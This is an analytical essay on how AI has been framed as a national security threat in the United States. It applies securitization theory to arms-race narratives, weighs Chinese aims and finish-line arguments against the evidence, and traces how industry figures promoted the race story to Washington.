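# The framing of AI as a national security threat: arms-race narratives and military institutions

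## What it means to treat AI as a security threat

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) much as they regulate medicines or aircraft, and debate the burden the rules impose. They can also treat it as a matter of national survival, in which a rival state may be about to gain an advantage and the usual rules must be set aside. Scholars of international relations use the word *securitization* for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security matter that justifies measures outside normal politics. Most of the evidence on the securitization of AI comes from the United States. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) traces the more confrontational American treatment of the technology to a belief that great powers are competing for it and to the priorities of military and defence institutions.

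### Speaker, audience and threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They belonged to a group of peace researchers that became the "Copenhagen School". Other scholars were extending the idea of security beyond armies to include poverty, human rights and the environment. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the Copenhagen School distrusted this because calling something a security matter tends to put the state at the centre and loosen the legal limits on what it may do. So Buzan and his co-authors kept the old, narrow meaning of security as survival, and asked how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival.

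On their account, securitization starts when a *securitizing actor*, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The threatened thing, or *referent object*, is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or a species. The declaration is a *securitizing move*, and it succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for exceptional measures against it, such as secrecy, special powers, force or the suspension of civil rights. The audience may be the whole public or a small circle of other officials.

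The mechanism comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use some sentences to do things as well as to describe the world. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is part of getting married. Declaring an existential threat is supposed to work similarly, by taking an issue out of ordinary bargaining and debate. Critical Legal Thinking compares terrorism with road traffic, which kills many more people each year but is accepted as a fact of life. Since September 2001, governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

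None of this settles whether a danger is real. To call an issue securitized, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, is to say that somebody's portrayal of it as a threat to survival was persuasive. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with George W. Bush bringing most Americans to believe that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. The securitization worked and the weapons did not exist. It can go the other way too, and a grave danger can fail to find an audience. So a demonstration that officials have securitized AI is no evidence that AI is harmless. (The slip is easy to make, because the vocabulary has a debunking ring to it.)

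Balzacq (2011), in *Securitization Theory*, concludes that defining something as a threat is a political choice. Others can therefore hold the people who make that choice to account for it, as well as holding leaders to account for failing to deal with threats. The Copenhagen School generally hoped to see issues return to normal politics, but some of its critics argue that climate change, for one, is dire enough that governments *should* securitize it to mobilize resources.

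### Threat, risk and normal politics

A government can take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes treating a danger as a threat from treating it as a risk, based on the kind of cause people have in mind. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army massing at the border, and people try to defeat it. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a town sitting below sea level behind an old dike, and people try to govern that condition over a long time, with some margin for error.

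Dutch flood protection illustrates the risk approach once it is well established. The Netherlands has a special law for it, a dedicated commissioner and a fund of about 1.25 billion euros a year until 2032. Mees and Surian describe these arrangements in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023). They found signs of risk framing in Dutch policy on water but could not say the same of policy on heat and drought, although all three respond to the same changing climate.

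*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) uses the distinction between threat and risk in a framework for comparing governments. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted that framework to AI, setting normal politics beside the two security framings. The first three rows of the table follow their version. The last row draws on Mees and Surian for the two security framings and on *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) for normal politics.

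| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says | Something is about to do direct harm to a thing we value, and its survival is at stake | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | This is an issue we can measure, adjust and govern |
| What the speaker demands | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance between this good and others |
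| What the framing justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs |
| Who typically acts | Military and police officials | Risk managers, scientists, insurers | Whoever usually handles the issue, as with education policy |

Scholars disagree about whether the middle column, risk politics, counts as securitization. Corry holds that it is distinct, with its own advantages and dangers, and that lumping the two together blurs a precise concept. Barquet and colleagues prefer a scale from normal policymaking to the classic emergency, with degrees of risk framing in between. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also use one word for both risk framing and emergency. This broader usage recognizes that a government which manages AI as a special risk is already treating it differently from most other technologies, but it blurs the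 boundary with normal politics. Rhinard and colleagues, studying climate adaptation in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, found risk-oriented securitization presented as "business as usual", which makes it hard for an observer to tell where normal politics stops.

The risk framing has drawbacks too. Barquet and colleagues warn that experts tend to manage risks far from public view, and that a picture of danger everywhere, all the time, can end up supporting broad controls over the population. A threat, by contrast, can in principle end, because somebody can defeat it.

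The table does not specify *whose* survival is at stake. The early theory concentrated on what Buzan and Wæver call the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups make friends and enemies of one another. Speakers find willing audiences at this level, but it is much harder to rally people around the safety of a single individual or of the whole world. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver returned to the larger scales that the theory had neglected and introduced *macrosecuritization*, meaning securitization on a scale above the nation. In the case of AI, the referent object at that scale is humanity. National securitization has the nation as its referent object.

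The scale of a framing and its type can vary separately. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk-based macrosecuritization, because they call for careful international governance but not for emergency powers. They class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, published in 2023, as threat-based, because it puts AI alongside nuclear war and calls for the risk to be treated as an urgent priority. The second label is debatable, since the statement names no enemy and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat a named adversary as one mark of threat-based language.

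### One model, four descriptions

Suppose a company trains an AI model that can break into well-guarded computer networks without human help. Testers confirm that it can, and nobody disputes their results. The case is made up, but several of the policies below come from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells.

A defence official might warn that China will soon build a model like this one, or steal it, and could then use it to attack the power grid. The official wants to protect the nation and believes time is short. On this view, the obvious first step is to make the company guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to run the model. Export controls come next, and perhaps a secret military programme to stay ahead. The most extreme step would be to attack the rival's data centres before it can finish its own model.

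An official in charge of critical infrastructure could see the same test results as evidence of a hazard to manage. To this official, it hardly matters whether the intruder is a spy, a criminal gang or a teenager, because the problem is weak networks and easy access to a powerful tool. The official wants tests before release, limits on who may use the model, and years of tedious work on hospital and water-company software, with no final victory expected.

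A trade regulator treats the model as a product. Companies will buy it to test their own defences and some buyers will misuse it, so the regulator looks for rules under which the benefits exceed the harm. One such rule might require the developer to report its training methods and test results. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed a similar duty on developers of models above a certain threshold. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that aviation and pharmaceutical companies face comparable requirements, and that nobody has to invoke security to justify them.

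Finally, a group of scientists might call the model a danger to humanity, because copies could spread beyond anyone's control and bring down networks that every country depends on. They might ask for an intergovernmental agency to register, monitor and control all systems above a given level of capability. This would go well beyond a reporting duty, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could set up such an agency.

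The framings start from the same model and test results but differ on who is dangerous, who needs protection, which officials take charge and how long the measures last. Some of the resulting policies still overlap. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that keeping model weights from China also keeps them from criminals. A measure alone therefore seldom reveals the framing that produced it, and an observer has to look at the reasons officials gave and the people they had to convince.

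Each description also makes assumptions that the test results alone cannot support. The defence official assumes that the rival is close behind and that being first would bring a lasting advantage. The infrastructure official assumes that defenders can patch faster than attackers can attack. The regulator assumes that mistakes will be small enough to correct afterwards, and the scientists assume that rival governments would submit to a common agency. Evidence can count for or against these assumptions because they are claims about the world, not just choices of emphasis.

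### Do the words do the work?

Wæver wrote in 1995 that saying "security" is itself an act. On the strongest reading, the right person can make something a security issue just by speaking in the right form. Balzacq calls this the "philosophical" view and contrasts it with a "sociological" one.

The two views differ first over what kind of event securitization is. On the philosophical view, it resembles a wedding or a bet, which takes effect if the participants meet fixed conditions. Balzacq thinks it is more like persuasion. Speakers use metaphors, emotions, silence and even lies, and the result depends on the circumstances and on how much power each side has. He also holds that speakers act from dispositions ingrained by their place in a profession or institution, so they need not be following a plan. In his view, speaker and audience shape each other, so the audience is not just a passive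 recipient. It follows that people can turn something into a security problem without intending to, and sometimes with hardly any speech. Balzacq grants that the two views are ideal types and that most actual studies mix them.

The concept of the audience has caused the most trouble for the original theory. Buzan and his co-authors held that securitization requires the audience's acceptance, but they said little about who the audience was or how anyone could tell that it had accepted. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair did not win over the British public on invading Iraq, but Parliament voted for the war. *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses Roe, who uses the case to distinguish moral support from formal support, and only formal support was needed to send the troops. A poll showing that the public does not regard AI as a national threat would therefore not settle whether securitization had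 occurred, because the audience that counted might have been a congressional committee.

Other scholars pay less attention to speeches and more to routine. Didier Bigo studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, whom he calls professionals of insecurity. In their daily work they grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, and all four came to be seen as security matters at the expense of other views of them. Basaran found that governments had used ordinary laws to create waiting zones inside airports, even though such zones look exceptional. If she is right, researchers who look for dramatic emergency powers will miss a good deal of securitization.

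The words-alone view looks hard to defend after this, and *‘Securitization’ revisited* reports that few scholars in the field would now leave context out. But if securitization can happen through routine, without a speech, an identifiable audience or an exceptional measure, it becomes difficult to say what would count as its absence. For AI, it is probably sensible to examine both what officials said and who accepted it, and which agencies were given responsibility for the issue. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that in the United States, the Department of Homeland Security became more involved with AI partly through its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. An office with that mission is likely to view AI as a potential threat even before officials publicly describe it as one.

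### Two proposed causes

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that two factors drive threat-based securitization of AI. The first is the perception of geopolitical competition, which frames worries about AI in terms of strategic rivalry and immediate threat. They single out the idea of an arms race in which AI will be pivotal to the global balance of power. The second is the structure of military and defence institutions, which tends to put national security ahead of global considerations. They attribute the other framings to administrative agencies, which turn extraordinary worries into routine management, and to scientists who see a worldwide risk and push for macrosecuritization.

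Arms-race narratives and military institutions fit the dispute over words and routines rather well. An arms-race narrative has an effect only if people tell it and others believe it. Institutional structure could have its effect without any narrative, because an organization whose job is to defend one country will judge any new technology by what it means for that country. Rhinard and colleagues, as summarised by Barquet and colleagues, give some independent reason to take institutions seriously. They argue that divided ministries, inherited ideas about danger and established interests can all deflect or block securitization, so a framing that takes hold in one part of government may fail in another.

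The claim that arms-race narratives and military institutions cause AI to be framed as a security threat is still a hypothesis. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed the language of twenty-five American texts from government, technical organizations and the press, and found that the framing varied with the kind of body that produced the text. This pattern would be expected if institutions shape the framing, but also if governments assign the threatening aspects of every technology to the defence ministry and the rest to other bodies. They also suggest that the framing may depend on the party in power, but call the evidence for this inconclusive. The effects of narratives and institutions are also hard to separate, since defence officials are among the people best placed to promote the idea of a race, and a government that accepts this idea has good reason to give them more say.

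## What the arms-race narrative claims and how well it fits the facts

The AI arms-race narrative combines five claims. The first is that the United States has a capable rival, usually China. The second is that both countries are pursuing the same goal. The third is that one of them will have won once it reaches a certain point. The fourth is that the winner will keep its lead. The fifth is that a country that slows down to test its systems or regulate its companies will let the other win. People who promote the narrative seldom separate these claims, and a listener who accepts the first, which is hard to dispute, can easily come away believing all five. But evidence for one claim gives little support to the others. For example, China can be a formidable competitor while pursuing a different goal from the United States.

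Much also depends on what people mean by "AI". Some mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. Others mean military applications, such as drone swarms or software that helps commanders choose targets. Still others mean the business of building models and chips and getting the world to use them. Since 2017 the narrative has shifted among these three meanings.

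### From Putin's remark to the Action Plan

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, described that view as commonplace in the world's capitals. Also in 2017, China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set a goal for 2030. According to CNAS, China aims to become *the* global leader in AI, while Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) says it aims to become *a* world leader, a goal that more than one country could achieve.

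American fears of losing an AI race began with the Chinese plan, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The terms "arms race" and "cold war" soon followed. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications along with major policy documents, and traced the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018. Officials were sometimes more careful. In 2018 Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense who wanted more money for AI, said there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it", according to Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In late 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang told a debate audience that the United States might already be losing the race. Pascal and Hwang quoted Yang and disagreed with him in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* (2019).

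At this stage the race was mostly for technological leadership in general. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, some senior officials came to think that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also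 arguing that democracies had to build AGI before authoritarian states did.

Under President Trump, the stated goal of the race changed again. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", the White House wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards. Arbel and Tokson (*The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026) point out that the plan also compares this contest with the space race, which did have an obvious end.

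So American officials kept using the word "race" while changing their minds about what the race was for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which could refer to any of the three prizes.

### Counting the arms in the arms race

He and Heeks think that people who speak of an "AI race" or "AI competition" are describing a rivalry, while those who speak of an "arms race" or a "cold war" are already making a small securitizing move. In practice the distinction is unclear. The White House wrote of dominance without using the word "arms", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race". Still, "arms race" has a technical meaning in international relations, so it is possible to check whether the term applies.

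In 2021 Scharre, who once led the Pentagon team that wrote the department's first policy on autonomous weapons, checked the arms-race claim against a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace's definition requires two or more states to increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of military competition and not for domestic reasons. Their foreign and defence policies must be closely interdependent, and their capabilities roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. The threshold distinguishes a race from routine modernization, since states usually buy new equipment with competitors in mind. Scharre says other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for a rapid, abnormal build-up, like that of the British and German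 navies before the First World War.

The United States and China arguably meet the conditions on interdependence and comparable strength, but Scharre argued that military AI did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's AI-related research and development at 5 billion dollars in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than 700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but mostly on things other than weapons, so including their money would raise the total while weakening the case for calling it an *arms* race. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon such as a missile.

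Later figures mostly support Scharre, but AI's share of the budget is so small that it could hardly affect the result of Wallace's test, which concerns total military spending. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview in October 2025, at the start of US fiscal year 2026, that AI still took only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. If everything else in the budget grew by 5 percent, the Pentagon would have to multiply its AI spending about sixfold in a single year to bring total growth to 10 percent.

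In January 2026 Trump called for a 2027 defence budget of 1.5 trillion dollars instead of 1 trillion. That 50 percent increase would exceed Wallace's threshold several times over, whatever AI's part in it. It would not prove an AI arms race, because Chinese spending would have to surge at the same time and rivalry would have to be the cause. But Scharre argued in 2021 that AI made up a very small part of the budget, and we can't infer much about a budget 50 percent larger from that share or from the 1 percent share in 2025.

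The Pentagon's spending on AI is also hard to determine. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly 800 million dollars in 2021 to 1.8 billion in 2024. Even the later figure is well under half of Bloomberg's estimate for 2020, so the two evidently count different things. The requests grew by about 31 percent a year. That rate would meet Wallace's threshold for an arms race, but he meant the threshold for whole military budgets, and spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base.

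A deeper problem with looking for an AI arms race in military budgets is that software is cheap compared with battleships, so two armed forces could compete fiercely over it with little effect on either budget. Scharre partly concedes this when he describes a possible "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more of its decisions to keep up with the other and neither gains. He is using the term in the looser sense that biologists apply to predators and prey. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and similarly found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but allow that it could include one in military applications.

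### What China says it wants

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter by Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that was in circulation by 2025, makes the sharpest attack on the premise that the United States and China are racing for the same prize. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny that China competes in AI, but he rejects the story that it is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

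In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and say the race to AGI is between American companies. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) similarly suggests that people project a fight between companies for market share onto the countries where those companies are based.

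Chinese planning documents support this reading. Transformer describes the AI+ Initiative as the most comprehensive blueprint for China's national strategy and found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The initiative concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries, with the economy and an ageing population as the pressing concerns. A co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's wrote the Transformer article, so it is not quite independent confirmation. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", whereas the 2017 plan had a goal and a date. The Chinese term for AGI is also milder than the English one and translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

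The government's inaction may be better evidence than its official documents, which reveal only the aims that officials are willing to publish. A state-led push for AGI, at least as Silicon Valley imagines it, would need an enormous concentration of computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to create one. Data centres on that scale are not easy to hide, unlike a secret research group.

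The gap between Chinese and American AI spending is weaker evidence than it looks that Chinese labs are not trying hard to build AGI. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But he also said that Chinese labs lack capital and that American export controls limit their access to chips. Labs under those limits would spend less even if they badly wanted AGI.

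*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Graylin, 2026) offers a better clue to Beijing's preferences. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying any, and remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested none had been sold. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have let its companies buy the chips. Beijing may have wanted to protect its own chip industry, but that is a different priority from reaching AGI first.

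This does not apply to every organization in China. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI, so some Chinese companies do fit the narrative's description of a rival. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, citing the chip sales.

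### Where the rivalry is real

The arms-race narrative fits the facts better when it is about AI in general rather than AGI. In their annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, the US intelligence agencies called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and judged that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. This is one government's account of its rival's aims, and it goes further than the milder translation of the 2017 goal. But Chinese leaders have also used competitive language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling a study session in October 2018 that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

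Chinese military planning provides stronger evidence. Chinese military writers divide modernization into three overlapping phases: mechanization, "informatization" (networks and data), and now "intelligentization". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* explains that planners expect the last phase to improve decisions and shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. The state also tries to remove barriers between civilian laboratories and military buyers under a policy called military-civil fusion.

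This planning has led to purchases. Researchers at Georgetown University examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence research institutes were the main suppliers, FPRI reports, but many less traditional vendors also won contracts. China is therefore a rival in military AI, and it wants much the same things as the Pentagon.

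China's government also has a securitization story of its own. Jinghan Zeng, in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilize local officials, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology make this easier, as does the leadership's concern for the security of the regime. If Zeng is right, it would be a mistake to picture an America that securitizes AI facing a China that treats it as ordinary economic policy. Yet the same scholar has written, in a passage that He and Heeks quote, that existing analyses "vastly exaggerate" China's progress in AI and the geopolitical threat it poses. The two positions fit together. A government can tell its own people that AI is vital to national security, and mean it, without joining a race to AGI. (In its official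 statements to foreigners, Beijing condemns talk of a new cold war as a smear.)

### Finish lines and lasting leads

A race also needs an end, and the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that military competition in AI has none. The space race ended, for most purposes, when Americans landed on the Moon. Armed forces will keep adding AI capabilities indefinitely, and a country that is ahead one year will have to defend its position the next. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a state could "win" in a lasting sense only by using a temporary lead to disable its rival for good, through conquest or a credible threat of annihilation. They say that anyone who has this in mind should say so openly.

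The essayist Gwern raises the same difficulty in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. He asks people who want to race what the United States would do with its lead if it got to AGI a year or two before China.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a leader can stay ahead, because knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Laboratories can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On this view, a leader that speeds up may also speed up its competitors.

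Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how that nobody can download, so a country can probably keep a lead in AI hardware for longer than a lead in AI models.

Armed forces have another reason to doubt that being first is decisive. Scharre told Rodriguez that in military revolutions, working out how to use a technology matters more than having it first or having the best version. According to The Cipher Brief, armed forces take years to absorb AI. A lead of a few months in the best models may therefore disappear before those models reach soldiers.

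The serious argument that the AI race has a finish line concerns AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this argument the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, the supply of human researchers no longer limits progress. Better systems build still better ones, so whoever crosses the threshold first improves fastest, and even a small lead widens. Followers in an ordinary industry can catch up by copying the leader, but here the leader would improve faster than they could copy.

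Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually show diminishing returns, and that electricity and hardware would hold the leader back. They may be right, but their reply is also a forecast. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that such a change is "plausible" at some point, and that the leader might then consolidate its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes the claim that China is racing for it. His critique is therefore compatible with the dominance doctrine, because there could be a lasting advantage to win even if only American companies are racing for it.

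The last premise, that restraint is defeat, depends heavily on this argument. If a lead of a few months could become permanent, even a short pause for testing might be ruinous. If followers catch up anyway, a pause does roughly as much harm as it would in other industries, and officials can weigh that harm against the benefits, as they do with medicines. Graylin observes that China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world and that its best models have nevertheless drawn closer to the American ones. They might have done so sooner under lighter rules, but their progress still counts against the claim that regulation loses races.

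Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading advocate of racing, saw restraint as one purpose of a lead. He wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that, with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on safety.

### If Beijing changes its mind

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China today, an advocate of racing can reply that the United States should race now, while it is ahead, because a rival's intentions can change faster than a lost lead can be regained. Aschenbrenner's argument did not require China to be racing already. He wrote that "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilized for AGI, the picture could start to look very different. The leadership might make that decision quickly, but the United States might then need years to rebuild its lead, and might never do so if AI had begun to improve itself by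 then.

The arms-race narrative has some support. Graylin, who thinks Washington has misjudged the race, accepts that the Chinese state can redirect the country's companies when it sees critical national interests at stake. Policy can also shift quickly. Chinese companies had long released their models' weights for anyone to download, with Beijing's support. Then in October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls that pointed to a possible change of course, according to CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026). Outsiders might also miss the early signs of a shift. One security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China has unreleased models about which Americans know little.

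Even if China decided to race, it would still need the chips. David Feith, who argues for a hard line on exports, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Factories and power stations take years to build and are hard to conceal, so the United States would probably have some warning, though better algorithms or stolen models could shorten it. Feith concludes that the advantage in computing will last only if policy preserves it. That supports guarding the chip supply and watching for signs of mobilization much more than it supports developing AGI as fast as possible or dropping safety tests.

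The reply is also too broad. Because intentions can always change, no evidence about what China wants could count against it, and it would apply equally to any other country with enough engineers and electricity. In Corry's terms, a China that *might* start racing is a risk, whereas the narrative officials use presents a threat, an adversary that is already racing. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

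### Which premises hold, and for which AI

The table applies each premise to the three kinds of AI that the narrative tends to treat as one. The entries are judgements based on evidence up to late 2026, and those in the first column are the most likely to change.

| Premise | AGI and superintelligence | Military applications | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a capable rival | Chinese companies, yes; the Chinese state, not visibly | Yes | Yes |
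| Both sides want the same prize | Little public evidence of it | Broadly yes: faster decisions and better weapons | Partly: both want the world to use their systems |
| There is a finish line | Possibly, if AI comes to improve itself rapidly | No | No |
| The winner keeps the lead | Possibly, on the same condition | Doubtful, because rivals copy and armies adopt slowly | Doubtful for models, likelier for chips |
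| Restraint is defeat | Only if a very short lead would be decisive | Sometimes, though a rushed system that fails is a loss too | Poorly supported |

No column supports all five premises. The rivalry is clearest in military and commercial AI, where no victory would be permanent. A permanent victory is conceivable only with AGI, but the evidence that the Chinese state is competing for AGI is the weakest of the three. If "arms race" fits any column, it fits the military one. But a speaker who says only "AI" can combine the rival from one column with the stakes from another, and few listeners will notice.

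## Who spreads the narrative and who accepts it

In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* with the words "America Must Win the AI War". Wang then headed Scale AI, a data company that had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. He had also told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer describes Wang as one of many executives who promote the race. It says some promoters are true believers, while others want contracts, lighter regulation or returns on their investments. Many probably have both kinds of motive. A financial interest is a good reason to check whether people without one give the same warning, though it doesn't make the warning false.

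### What the speakers want

Defence contractors want the Pentagon to buy more AI. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has said that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period.

The big consumer technology companies have mostly cited the race with China to resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says opponents made similar arguments against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz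 paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

AI developers have also asked for money and infrastructure. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still found no sign of such a project. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes similar competitive language from Anthropic's and Google's comments.

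The race can give investors a reason to buy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly after publishing it, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may well be sincere, since someone who believed the essay would also make these investments.

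Some of the people who fear a Chinese lead have less to sell. Transformer traces much of the Biden administration's thinking about AGI to a cluster that included Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND, a large research organization. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a worry about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into a worry about China, which might misuse AI or reach AGI first. People who had started with a risk ended up with a threat. Their independence from the industry was incomplete, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic. (The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.)

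Most of these speakers are American, but Europeans use the metaphor too. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. One of the four dominant frames described AI as a journey that is also a race. Industry speakers told this story using the same logic each time, while campaigners and academics had no shared story. That consistency may have helped the race story spread, although Stone's sample can't show how many listeners it convinced.

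### From a Google executive to federal policy

Eric Schmidt's warnings about China show how a claim can move from a technology company into government. In November 2017 Schmidt was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. According to *Google Exec* (2017), a Military.com report, he told a conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and "dominate" by 2030.

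Five months later, while still on Alphabet's board, he testified in a personal capacity before the House Armed Services Committee. Schmidt (2018), in *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, warned that without a unified effort the Pentagon would soon be unable to catch up to its competitors in AI. He urged it to set up a central AI office, which his Pentagon advisory board had first proposed 18 months before. The proposal therefore predated China's 2017 AI plan, and fear of China gave it more force. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had told the same committee five days earlier that he was looking at a joint AI office. Defense News reported that he had embraced the idea as officials grew more concerned about Chinese investment.

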